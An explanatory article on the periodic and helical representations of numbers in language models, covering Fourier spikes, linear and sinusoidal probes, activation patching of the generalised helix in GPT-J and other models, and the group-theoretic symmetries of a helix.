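# Helical and partly periodic number representations in language models

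## What does it mean for a model to represent numbers periodically?

A large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, represents each word, punctuation mark and number as a vector, a list of several thousand values, and does all further computation on these vectors. When researchers compare the vectors for 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, they find that some components repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps, while another grows with the size of the number. The model learns this pattern during training. The repeating components trace circles, and together with the growing component they trace a curve that researchers call a generalised helix.

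A model represents numbers periodically to the extent that its vector for n contains periodic components. A component has period T if it takes the same value for n and n + T. The simplest example is the pair cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. With T = 10, each step from n to n + 1 moves the point 36 degrees round the circle, so 7, 17 and 27 all land in the same place. Goodfire's 2026 post *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* gives the example of 17, which sits at 1 on the circle of period 2, 2 on that of period 5, 7 on that of period 10 and 17 on that of period 100. Each position is the remainder when 17 is divided by the period. All the numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by T form a residue class mod T, so 7, 17 and 27 belong to the same residue class mod 10.

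### From the text "17" to a prediction

Given the prompt "17 + 5 =", a program called the tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, the units the model works on, and replaces each token with its index in a fixed vocabulary. How many tokens 17 becomes depends on the model. Meta's Llama 3 has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, while Mistral 7B has one token per digit (Levy and Geva, *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, 2024). Of two older open models, GPT-J has single tokens for the numbers up to 361 and Pythia-6.9B for those up to 557 (Kantamneni and Tegmark, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, 2025).

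Both ways of splitting numbers into tokens are still in use. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen among the model families with single-digit tokens, and the latest open GPT models among those with a token for every number of one to three digits. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports token counts from September 2026 that are consistent with two Claude models grouping three digits per token.

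If a model has a single token for 17, that token's index is an arbitrary label. It doesn't encode the digits 1 and 7, or the fact that 17 and 27 end in the same digit, so the model can only learn these things from training.

The model next looks up the token's row in a large table. This row is the number embedding, the vector for 17 before any layer has processed it. It has 4,096 entries in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the three models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark studied addition. At each token position the embedding starts off a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output:

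new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention layers move information between positions. In the example, they can copy information about 17 and 5 to the position of the equals sign, where the model has to produce the answer. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It passes that position's vector through simple units, typically four times as many as the vector has entries, and adds the result to the vector.

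Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so what it writes stays there until another layer cancels it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that different pieces of information can therefore occupy different directions of the same vector without disturbing one another. For example, the same vector can represent a number's last digit on a circle and its size along a straight direction.

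After the last layer, which is the 28th in GPT-J and the 32nd in Llama 3.1 8B, a final matrix converts the residual stream at the equals sign into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If the model gets the sum right, "22" has the highest logit. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and measured an accuracy of 80.5% for GPT-J, 77.2% for Pythia-6.9B and 98.0% for Llama 3.1 8B.

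### How researchers look for a circle in 4,096 dimensions

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of vectors spreads out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. If the vectors for 0 to 9 lay on a tilted circle in a 4,096-dimensional space, the first two components would recover the circle's plane, and plotting the vectors on them would show the circle. But the first two components can miss a small circle if the vectors spread more widely in other directions.

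The discrete Fourier transform measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each possible period. To apply it to a model's number representations, researchers multiply the vector for each number n by cos(2πn/T), where T is the period, and add up the products over all N numbers. They then do the same with sin(2πn/T). The power at period T is the sum of the squared lengths of the two resulting vectors, divided by N.

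Suppose one entry of the vector is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. At period 2 the cosine also alternates between +1 and −1, so every product is 1 and the sum is N. At every other period in the transform, the products sum to zero. This kind of peak is called a Fourier spike. Apart from its constant average, an entry that depends only on the last digit can have power only at periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. We would therefore expect spikes at 2, 5 and 10 from a model whose vectors encode last digits.

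A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's vectors, without changing the model. To test for last digits, they train the probe on the vectors of some numbers, labeled with their remainders mod 10, and it fits flat boundaries between the ten residue classes. They then test it on numbers left out of the training. If it classifies those correctly, the residue classes are separable. Levy and Geva used a circular variant, which maps each vector to a point in a plane and reads the digit from the point's angle.

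A spike does not guarantee that a probe will succeed. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same text as a transformer, the architecture that nearly all language models use. The LSTM's number embeddings had more power at period 10 than the transformer's, but a linear probe sorted them by last digit no better than chance.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 23 × 17 = 391. The last digit, 1, follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit might succeed by detecting the 21. The model may also carry information that plays no part in its answer.

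Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation by replacing that activation and measuring how the output changes. For example, researchers run the model on "17 + 5 =" and store the residual stream at the token 17. They then run it on "42 + 5 =" and replace the residual stream at the token 42 with the stored vector. If the score of "22" goes up, the stored vector carried information about the first number that later layers use.

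*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of the swap matters. Moving a vector from the run with the right answer into the run with the wrong one tests whether it is enough to restore the answer, while the reverse swap tests whether the original vector was needed. Both tests detect only the effects of differences between the two prompts. A patch between "17 + 5 =" and "42 + 5 =" gives no information about how the model recognises that it is doing addition, since both prompts ask for a sum. Researchers can also patch in an artificial vector, for example one that keeps only the circles, and measure how much of the effect remains.

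### Clocks, last digits and groups

Group theory is the mathematics of repetition. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a member of the set. When combining three or more members in a given order, it doesn't matter which neighbors are combined first. One member, the identity, leaves every member it is combined with unchanged, and each member has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The integers (…, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …) form a group under addition, called Z. Its identity is 0, and the inverse of 17 is −17.

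The hours on a clock face also form a group. Five hours after 10 o'clock it is 3 o'clock, adding twelve hours changes nothing, and adding seven hours undoes adding five. This is the cyclic group Z/12. The group Z/T consists of the remainders 0 to T − 1 under addition that wraps around. Last digits behave as Z/10, where 7 + 5 gives 2 because 12 ends in 2, and the inverse of 7 is 3 because 10 ends in 0. (Z is also cyclic, since repeated steps of 1 or −1 reach every integer, but only the finite groups Z/T wrap around.) If the members of Z/T sit at equal angles on a circle, adding a number is a rotation. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), a paper on networks that learn wrap-around addition, starts from this picture.

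A group acts on a set when each member of the group moves the elements of the set around according to two rules. The identity leaves every element in place, and moving by g and then by h has the same effect as moving by g + h. For example, Z/12 acts on the positions of an hour hand. Z acts on the ten last digits by addition, since adding 17 to a number that ends in 5 gives a number that ends in 2, whatever the other digits are. Adding 17 has the same effect on the last digit as adding 7, and adding 10 has the same effect as adding 0.

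The orbit of an element is everything the action can reach from it. If a clock hand starts at 12 and moves only in steps of three hours, it reaches 12, 3, 6 and 9, and these four positions are the orbit of 12. The orbit of the last digit 7 under steps of one is all ten digits. From the number 17, steps of one in either direction reach every integer without wrapping around, while steps of ten reach …, 7, 17, 27, 37, …, which is the residue class of 17 mod 10.

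Months are cyclic in this sense. January follows December, and twelve steps from any month lead back to it, so Z/12 acts on the months. Whole numbers are not cyclic. If Z/10 acted on them with "add one" as its basic step, ten steps would leave every number unchanged, but ten steps take 17 to 27, a different number with the same last digit. The table shows which parts of 17 come back after various steps.

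| Number | Remainder mod 2 | mod 5 | mod 10 | mod 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 17 |
| 18 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 18 |
| 27 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 27 |
| 117 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 17 |

The numbers 17 and 117 have the same positions on all four circles with these periods. Adding a circle of period 1,000, or one for the hundreds digit, would separate those two but not 17 from 1,017, and any finite set of circles with whole-number periods eventually repeats. A component that keeps growing does not repeat, such as a magnitude direction, along which the vector moves steadily as the number gets larger.

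### Why circles are a puzzle

It is puzzling that language models place numbers on circles, since the number sequence never returns to its start and ordinary addition seems to call for a straight line. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) studied a toy network that adds the vectors of two numbers and passes the result to a decoder that outputs their sum. If the network is perfect and its decoder never gives two different inputs the same output, then x(5) + x(9) must equal x(6) + x(8), where x(n) is the vector for n, because both pairs of numbers add up to 14. Enough constraints of this kind force the vectors into the form x(n) = a + nb, with a and b fixed, which puts them at evenly spaced points on a line. When the task was addition that wraps around, the vectors formed a circle instead. In both cases the shape followed the group behind the task. By that logic,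 the numbers in ordinary text should lie on a line, since they mostly do not wrap around.

An obvious explanation for the periods is decimal notation, in which the last digit repeats every ten numbers and the last two digits repeat every hundred. Kantamneni and Tegmark thought the periods made sense for this reason, and added that knowing whether a number is even is useful for many tasks.

This explanation is probably right in large part, but it leaves questions open. A model with one token for 17 never receives the digits separately, which is why Levy and Geva called their result surprising. Digits could also be mere labels, and ten labels can occupy ten unrelated places, without 8 lying between 7 and 9 or a ring closing from 9 back to 0.

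The circles of period 2, 5 and 10 seem redundant, because a number's remainder mod 100 already determines its remainders mod 2, 5 and 10. Goodfire describes this redundancy as an open question and suggests that large circles are imprecise. This is plausible because consecutive numbers such as 16 and 17 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of period 100, but 180 degrees apart on the circle of period 2.

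### How the finding arose

Researchers first found circular representations of numbers in very small networks trained on a single task. In January, Power, Burda and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to fill in missing entries in operation tables, such as a table for addition mod 97 (*Grokking*, 2022). Each number was a separate symbol with no digits. When plotted, the trained networks' vectors for modular arithmetic tended to form circles or cylinders. Liu and colleagues followed with their line-and-circle experiments in May.

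Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers mod 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). A Fourier transform of its embeddings showed appreciable power at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. The network turned each input into sines and cosines and combined them using the trigonometric identities for cos(a + b) and sin(a + b), which amounts to rotating one number's position on a circle by the other number's angle. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance. The periodic representation is not very surprising, because addition mod 113 is itself cyclic.

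Surprisingly, periodic number representations also appear in models trained on ordinary text. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found strong components with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of many such models. When they trained the same architecture to add from random initialization, without pretraining it on text, it did not develop these components and its answers were less accurate. Later that year, Levy and Geva used circular probes to recover every digit of a number, with an average accuracy of 91% in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, although the two models split numbers into tokens differently.

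In February 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the circles and the straight direction in one formula, the generalised helix, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extended the evidence for wave-like number representations to six models from three families, this time with numbers inside natural sentences. By 2026, Fu and colleagues had probed the number embeddings of eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. In all eight, the residue classes mod 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfectly separable.

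## What is the evidence that numbers lie on a helix?

The most direct evidence comes from Kantamneni and Tegmark, who looked for patterns in the vectors of whole numbers and wrote a formula that combines those patterns. They then replaced a model's vectors with ones computed from the formula and tested how well the model could still add. They did most of this work on GPT-J, because its MLPs are simpler than Llama's, and repeated the main tests on Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

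### From the spectrum to a formula

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on the whole numbers up to 360 and recorded the residual stream after the first layer. They used this instead of the number embeddings because earlier research had found the first layer very important in numerical tasks. They took the Fourier transform along the number sequence and averaged the result over the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. The spectrum has clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, and many long-period components.

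The peak at period 2 appears when the transform covers 360 numbers but disappears when it covers 361. A likely reason is that a transform over N numbers includes only periods that fit into N a whole number of times. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 all fit into 360, but none fits into 361, which is 19 × 19. Kantamneni and Tegmark count this sensitivity to the number of inputs as a limitation and rely on later tests to justify period 2.

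Kantamneni and Tegmark found the growing component with PCA. For the numbers 0 to 99, the first principal component rises in a nearly straight line. It jumps at 100, and they fitted the helix only to numbers below that. In a blog post about the paper, they also justify including a growing component by noting that it isn't clear how a model could use the circles alone to tell which of two numbers is larger.

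Their formula for the vector of a number a is

h(a) = C B(a)ᵀ

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

B(a) is a list of nine values. The first is the number a itself, and the other eight are its coordinates on four circles, two for each circle. The matrix C has nine columns, each a direction in the model's 4,096-dimensional space. The vector for a is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by the matching value in B(a). With a single circle, this would describe an ordinary helix, like a corkscrew. The generalised helix has four circles that share one straight direction.

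For 17, the nine values are about 17, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, 0.48 and 0.88. For 27, the first value becomes 27 and the last two become about −0.13 and 0.99. The other six stay the same because both numbers end in 7. The third value, sin(πa), is zero for every whole number a, so only eight of the nine values vary between whole numbers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark took the periods 2, 5 and 10 from peaks in the spectrum, but 100 was partly an assumption. They were wary of long periods but chose 100 because the spectrum was fairly strong there and because people write numbers in base 10.

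Their caution makes sense because a component that grows with the number also produces power at long periods, so this power need not come from a circle. A wave of period 100 completes only one cycle between 0 and 99, so a fit to these numbers cannot show that it repeats. Over this range, the sine of period 100 also resembles a falling line (its correlation with the number a is about −0.78). The columns of C are mostly at right angles to each other, but the columns for this sine and the linear term overlap.

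Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) later found better evidence for period 100. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, they gave Llama 3.1 8B sums of two numbers from 1 to 100. They trained linear probes on the residual stream at the last token to recover the sine and cosine of the answer for every period from 1 to 150. Because the answers ran up to 200, a wave of period 100 could repeat. The probes reliably recovered periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The helix formula includes all of these except 20 and 50.

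### Fitting the helix

To find C, Kantamneni and Tegmark used the residual stream vector at the token for the first number in prompts of the form "a+b=". The model processes tokens from left to right, so this vector doesn't depend on b, and each layer has one vector for each of the hundred numbers. They reduced these vectors to 100 dimensions with PCA. For each dimension, they used linear regression to find the nine coefficients that best reproduce the hundred observed values from B(a). Finally, they reversed the PCA step to turn the coefficients into directions in the full space.

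They did this separately at each layer, and also with every smaller combination of the four periods. The formula has three functions with one period, five with two, and so on. In the fit to GPT-J's embeddings, circles with longer periods are generally larger, and the largest is the one that rests partly on an assumption.

### Putting the formula's vectors into the model

A formula can fit the vectors well without capturing anything the model uses, so Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching with artificial vectors. To test the number 17, for example, they patched in the vector that the formula gives for 17 and measured how much the logit of the right answer went up. They averaged this increase over 100 pairs of prompts, using only sums that the model gets right.

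They compared the helix with four alternatives. The first was the model's real vector for 17, which shows how much effect to expect from any replacement at that position. The second used the circles without the straight direction. The third kept only the first nine principal components of the real vector, which is a demanding comparison because PCA assumes nothing about the vectors' shape. The fourth was a polynomial in the powers a, a², ..., a⁹, which has as many functions as the helix but no periodic ones.

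The table gives the largest increase in the right answer's logit at any layer, for addition and five other tasks in GPT-J.

| Task | Real vector | Helix | Circles only | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5, for even a | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
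| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

On addition, the helix has 86% of the effect of the real vector, compared with 74% for the principal components and 37% for the polynomial. The gap between the helix and the polynomial is the best evidence here that the periodic shape matters, since both are smooth functions of a with nine terms. The circles alone reach 82%, so the straight direction adds little on this test. The score measures only the logit of the right answer, not how often the patched model would give that answer.

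The helix does worse than the principal components on division, multiplication and the equation. The equation result is the most surprising, because the model only has to repeat the number it was given. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the vectors may contain structure that the helix misses, and they limit their main claim to addition. The polynomial does exactly as well as the helix on division and nearly as well on multiplication, so the circles seem to add little beyond a smooth curve on those two tasks. Periods missing from the formula, such as the 20 and 50 that Feucht and colleagues recovered, might explain some of the helix's shortfall, but neither group tested this.

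The scores for a mod 2 are all close to 1, and the differences between them are probably too small to mean much.

The fits also work much better on the output of GPT-J's first layer than on its number embeddings. So in GPT-J, the helix that matters for addition is largely in place after one layer, and the embeddings contain a weaker version of it.

### Could the helix be an artifact of the fit?

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the helix fits only because sines and cosines are flexible enough to fit almost anything. They shuffled the numbers, so that the vector for 17 might carry the label 62, and fitted the helix again. Patching in this helix had no meaningful effect. They also fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched with the remaining 20%. The helix and the circles still did better than the principal components, so the formula works for numbers that were not used to fit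 it. The results also held for the second number in the sum.

In another test, they left out every number ending in 3 and fitted a helix using only the straight direction and the circle of period 100. When they projected the missing numbers onto this helix, each landed roughly where it should. For example, 93 fell between 89 and 95. This is good evidence that the curve is continuous, but it doesn't show that the curve repeats, because any smooth path through the numbers would give a similar result.

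They also removed only the helix's directions from the residual stream. This damaged GPT-J's addition about as much as removing the whole vector, even though the helix takes up at most nine of 4,096 dimensions. GPT-J's addition therefore depends on something in those directions. But the test removes everything in them, however it is arranged, so it can't show that the information forms a helix. The evidence for that shape comes from the patching comparisons.

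In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the helix and the circles also beat the other fits for most numbers of functions. In Llama, a helix for the answer fits considerably less well at the equals sign, as Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge. Kumar and colleagues compared several shapes at that position in the same three models. The clearest cases favored a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes) or a torus, which they see as refining the helix.

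Feucht and colleagues found independent evidence of periodic components in Llama. They changed the positions on the circles to match a different sum without changing the prompt. For example, if the prompt asks for the month four months after March, the model's internal sum is 3 + 4 = 7 and the answer is July. Setting the circles to 6 should change the answer to June. The outputs generally shifted towards the intended answer. However, they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, which they take as a sign that the periodic components may not fully control the answer.

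### Peaks in the number embeddings

The helix formula built on earlier work by Zhou and colleagues on number embeddings. They applied the Fourier transform to the embeddings of 0 to 520 in GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, treating each entry of the vector as a function of the number. The strongest short periods were 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, which are all consistent with a component that depends only on the last digit. The helix formula does not include the period of 2.5.

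Another experiment tested whether the embeddings help a model learn to add. A small GPT-2 trained on addition from random initialization reached an accuracy of only 54%. With pretrained embeddings that were kept fixed, and the other layers still trained from random initialization, it reached 100% in all five runs. This shows that pretrained embeddings contain something very useful for addition. It doesn't show that the periodic components are responsible, because pretrained embeddings also differ from random ones in other ways, such as grouping numbers by size.

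Fu and colleagues, whose LSTM had such peaks without separable residue classes, also proved that a linear classifier cannot tell the residue classes mod T apart unless the embeddings have some power at period T or its fractions, but that no amount of power guarantees it can. Their proof uses numbers arranged on a line. Suppose a model puts the numbers in order, with an extra gap after every number ending in 9. The gaps recur every ten numbers, so the spectrum has a peak at period 10. But the numbers ending in 7 are spread along the whole line, with other numbers between them. A linear classifier with ten classes can cut the line into at most ten intervals, so if the line is long, it will do hardly better than chance.

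### Reading off the exact number

If number vectors consist of waves with several periods, it should be possible to recover the exact number from them. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, using the embeddings of Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. These models all have a separate token for each number from 0 to 999.

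That makes it hard to train a probe. There is only one embedding for 42, so an ordinary classifier can't learn to recognise 42 without having seen the very vector it will be tested on. Kadlčík and colleagues solved this by giving the probe a fixed list of sines and cosines for every number. The probe scores each candidate number n by

score(n) = (W_out s(n)) · (W_in x)

where x is the embedding, s(n) is the list for n, and the dot multiplies the two resulting vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Training adjusts the matrices W_in and W_out, and the probe's answer is the number with the highest score. Since s(n) exists for every number, the probe can pick one that it never met in training.

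They compared this sinusoidal probe with three others. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the embedding's entries and rounds it to the nearest whole number. A logarithmic probe does the same on a logarithmic scale. A binary probe has the same form as the sinusoidal probe but uses a number's binary digits instead of sines and cosines. They divided the numbers into 20 parts and tested each probe on numbers left out of its training, with all 1,000 numbers as possible answers.

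The sinusoidal probe was consistently the most accurate, and nearly perfect on most models. When Kadlčík and colleagues shuffled the embeddings or replaced them with random vectors, its accuracy fell to zero, so its success depended on information in the original embeddings.

They see this as contradicting earlier work that described number values as linearly encoded, which seems too strong. A linear probe must be accurate to within half a unit across the whole range to identify the right number out of 1,000, so a little noise could make it fail even if the embedding has a real magnitude direction. The result does show that the waves encode the value much more precisely than any single direction.

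It doesn't confirm the four periods of the helix, however, because the sinusoidal probe can mix many frequencies freely. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, several of the same researchers used a stricter version. Each feature in the new probe is a single wave,

amplitude × sin(phase + frequency × n)

and training finds the three constants. They tested it at every layer of six models, on numbers in ordinary sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking. The two sinusoidal probes exceeded 80% accuracy in all but two cases and 90% in most, again on numbers left out of training. The first and last layers were the hardest. Probes trained on ordinary sentences also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did not carry over well to ordinary sentences. This is a reason for caution about the helix fits, which all come from short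 arithmetic prompts.

The researchers also compared the frequencies in different models' number embeddings and found that the 63 strongest were the same in every model. They chose 63 because it was the largest number for which the agreement was perfect, so the result is less striking than it sounds. Still, the agreement was much weaker for common tokens that were not numbers.

Some evidence suggests that errors in the waves cause errors in arithmetic. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3, the sinusoidal probe misread the embeddings of four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted these embeddings until the probe read them correctly. The error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. The experiment is small, as they acknowledge, but the improvement is informative because they adjusted the embeddings using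 only the probe, without any arithmetic problems.

OLMo 2 32B is an exception. Its embeddings show little of the wave pattern and the sinusoidal probe does poorly on them, yet the model gets only 0.05% of additions wrong. A model can therefore add very accurately without regular waves in its embeddings. OLMo 2 32B may still build them in later layers, but Kadlčík and colleagues looked only at the embeddings, and the follow-up excluded models with more than 30 billion parameters.

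### Larger models

The helix has been tested with both fitting and patching in only three models, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters. For larger models, there is evidence of periodic components but not of the complete helix. Kadlčík and colleagues applied sinusoidal probes to models with up to 72 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the embeddings of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS, Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3.

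Linear probes can also separate numbers in DeepSeek-V3's embeddings by their remainders for periods unrelated to 10. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probes scored 84 for mod 7 and 92 for mod 9, compared with −10 and 11 for Llama 3 8B. So the embeddings of at least one very large model contain numerical information that is hard to find in smaller models, and a helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 may describe the larger model's embeddings less completely.

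Researchers outside the companies that make closed models can only study the models' answers. Zhou and colleagues found that when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made mistakes in addition, they were always off by a multiple of 10. For Google's PaLM-2, this was true of 87% of mistakes. We would expect such errors from a model that gets the last digit right from its circles but is less accurate about the number's size. This is only weak evidence, though, because a model that added digit by digit and sometimes failed to carry would make the same kind of mistake.

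## Which symmetry does a helix have, and which does it lack?

A symmetry of a curve is a map that takes the curve onto itself. On an ideal helix, each integer k gives a symmetry that sends the point for each number n to the point for n + k. These symmetries combine like integers under addition, so the group Z acts on the helix. The cyclic group Z/10 does not, because ten steps increase the number by ten instead of returning to the starting point. Z/10 acts only on what remains after we remove the magnitude direction.

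These statements are exact for the helix formula. The vectors in real models follow it only approximately.

### The shift map

Take the simplest case, a helix with one circle of period 10 and one straight direction. Four values describe the number n:

(1, n, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10))

The constant 1 lets a linear map turn n into n + 1. A linear map always leaves the zero vector in place, so it can't do this with n alone. If one of the coordinates is always 1, the map can add that coordinate to n.

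The shift map has to turn the list for n into the list for n + 1. The first value stays 1 and the second goes up by 1. The trigonometric addition formulas give the other two, which amount to a rotation by 36 degrees. As a matrix, the shift map is

```
      | 1   0      0         0     |
M  =  | 1   1      0         0     |
      | 0   0   cos 36°   -sin 36° |
      | 0   0   sin 36°    cos 36° |
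```

The zeros divide M into two blocks that do not affect each other. The upper block, with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), moves the point along the line, and the lower block rotates it around the circle. Applying M k times adds k to n and rotates the point by 36k degrees. Taking j steps and then k steps has the same effect as taking j + k steps, and zero steps change nothing. These are the two rules for a group action, so Z acts exactly.

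In an action of Z/10, ten steps must also change nothing. The lower block meets this condition because ten rotations of 36 degrees make a full turn, but the upper block adds 10 to the second value. For example, ten steps take the list for 17, about (1, 17, −0.31, −0.95), to (1, 27, −0.31, −0.95). If we delete the second value, the lists for 17 and 27 become identical, and Z/10 acts on the three values that remain.

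Deleting that value loses information. On the helix, only a shift of five steps takes 17 to 22. Without the magnitude direction, shifts of 5, 15, 25 or −5 steps would all do so. Mathematicians call a set a torsor for a group when, for any two elements of the set, exactly one member of the group takes the first to the second. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) gives the twelve months as an example, with Z/12 as the group. Similarly, the integers are a torsor for Z, and the ten last digits are a torsor for Z/10.

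The generalised helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark has circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100, so its shift map rotates them by 180, 72, 36 and 3.6 degrees. Ten steps restore the first three circles but turn the last one by 36 degrees. If we remove only the magnitude direction, the group that acts on the rest is therefore Z/100. To get an action of Z/10, we also have to remove the circle of period 100.

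### Why no finite group can produce the line

No finite group, not even a larger cyclic one, can also account for the line, because a finite group can take a point to only finitely many places, while the points of an ideal helix go on forever.

That argument is not quite enough, because a model has only finitely many number tokens. A better one uses just 7, 17 and 27. On the ideal helix, these numbers lie on a straight line, because they occupy the same position on the circle and are evenly spaced along the magnitude direction. Suppose a finite group acts on the space by affine maps, which are linear maps followed by a fixed displacement. Each map shuffles the points of an orbit, so it leaves their average in place. Averaging the ordinary squared distance over all the group's maps gives a new squared distance that no map in the group changes. By this measure, all points of the orbit are equally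 far from their average, so in ordinary coordinates they lie on an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. A straight line meets an ellipsoid in at most two points, so 7, 17 and 27 can't all belong to one orbit of a finite group.

However, a short arc of a very large circle can look like a line. On a circle of period 10,000, the numbers 0 to 99 would cover less than 4 degrees. The argument rules out an exact line, but only measurements can show whether a model's magnitude direction is straight or slightly curved.

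The same reasoning covers compact groups, which can be infinite but whose members form a closed and bounded set, as the rotations of a circle do. The survey *A panorama of positivity* (Belton, Guillot and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula for the distances that such a group can leave unchanged. The squared distance is a weighted sum of terms that stay between fixed limits, and the weights have a finite total. The distance therefore has an upper limit, whereas the distance between 0 and n on a helix has no upper limit as n increases.

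We can also see the problem in the matrices. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each member, so that combining two members corresponds to multiplying their matrices. It is irreducible if the only subspaces that all the matrices map into themselves are the whole space and the zero vector. Storan and colleagues note that any unitary representation, in which the matrices preserve length, splits into irreducible ones. The averaging trick makes every representation of a finite or compact group unitary in suitable coordinates, so every such representation splits.

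The upper block of M does not split. It leaves the direction (0, 1) unchanged, but splitting it would require a second direction that the block maps into itself. Any such direction would have the form (1, b), and the block sends (1, b) to (1, b + 1), which points in a different direction. The block's powers also grow without limit, since k steps add k. Z can have such a representation because it is neither finite nor compact. Storan and colleagues' theory of word embeddings deals with finite and compact groups, so it covers the months but not an unbounded line.

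### Distances on the helix

Suppose that neighboring numbers are a distance s apart along the magnitude direction, and that the circle has radius r and lies at right angles to that direction. Two numbers that differ by d are sd apart along the line. On the circle, they are 36d degrees apart, which gives a straight-line distance of 2r sin(πd/10), ignoring the sign. Pythagoras' theorem combines the two:

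distance² = s²d² + 4r² sin²(πd/10)

*Analytic theories around the simplest screw* (Suzuki, 2023) gives the same result for the curve (cos t, sin t, t) in the equivalent form 2(1 − cos d) + d², where d is the difference between two values of t.

The table shows distances from 17 when r = 1 and s = 0.05.

| Number | Difference d | Line part, s²d² | Circle part, 4r² sin²(πd/10) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
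| 18 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 19 | 2 | 0.01 | 1.38 | 1.18 |
| 22 | 5 | 0.0625 | 4 | 2.02 |
| 27 | 10 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 37 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 117 | 100 | 25 | 0 | 5.00 |

With these values, 17 is closer to 27 than to 18, and farther from 22 than from 37. The order depends on the ratio of s to r, and if s were more than about 0.062 times r, 17 would be closer to 18 than to 27. For differences above 40, the line part exceeds the circle part, because two points on a circle of radius 1 are never more than 2 apart.

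The formula contains only the difference d, so the helix has translation symmetry. For example, 17 and 22 are as far apart as 18 and 23, or 90 and 95. The sign of d doesn't matter either, so the helix also has a reversal symmetry. Reversing the order of the numbers around 17, which swaps 16 with 18 and 7 with 27, preserves every distance. For the ordinary helix in three dimensions, this reversal is a half turn about the line that passes through the point for 17 and crosses the axis at right angles.

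Kantamneni and Tegmark measured such distances in GPT-J after the first layer. Among the numbers 0 to 99, they found a clear period of 10. The distances also grew with the difference between the numbers, but less than proportionally. The circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100 could not produce this growth by themselves, because they would put 90 much closer to 0 than 50 is. We would expect a line combined with circles to produce this pattern, since the circles contribute a lot at small differences but can't contribute more than their diameters at large ones.

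For a generalised helix, the formula has one sine term for each circle. It holds only if the circles and the line are all at right angles to one another and no circle is stretched into an ellipse. In GPT-J, the sine of period 100 overlaps with the magnitude direction. Such an overlap adds a term to the squared distance that depends on where the two numbers are as well as how far apart they are.

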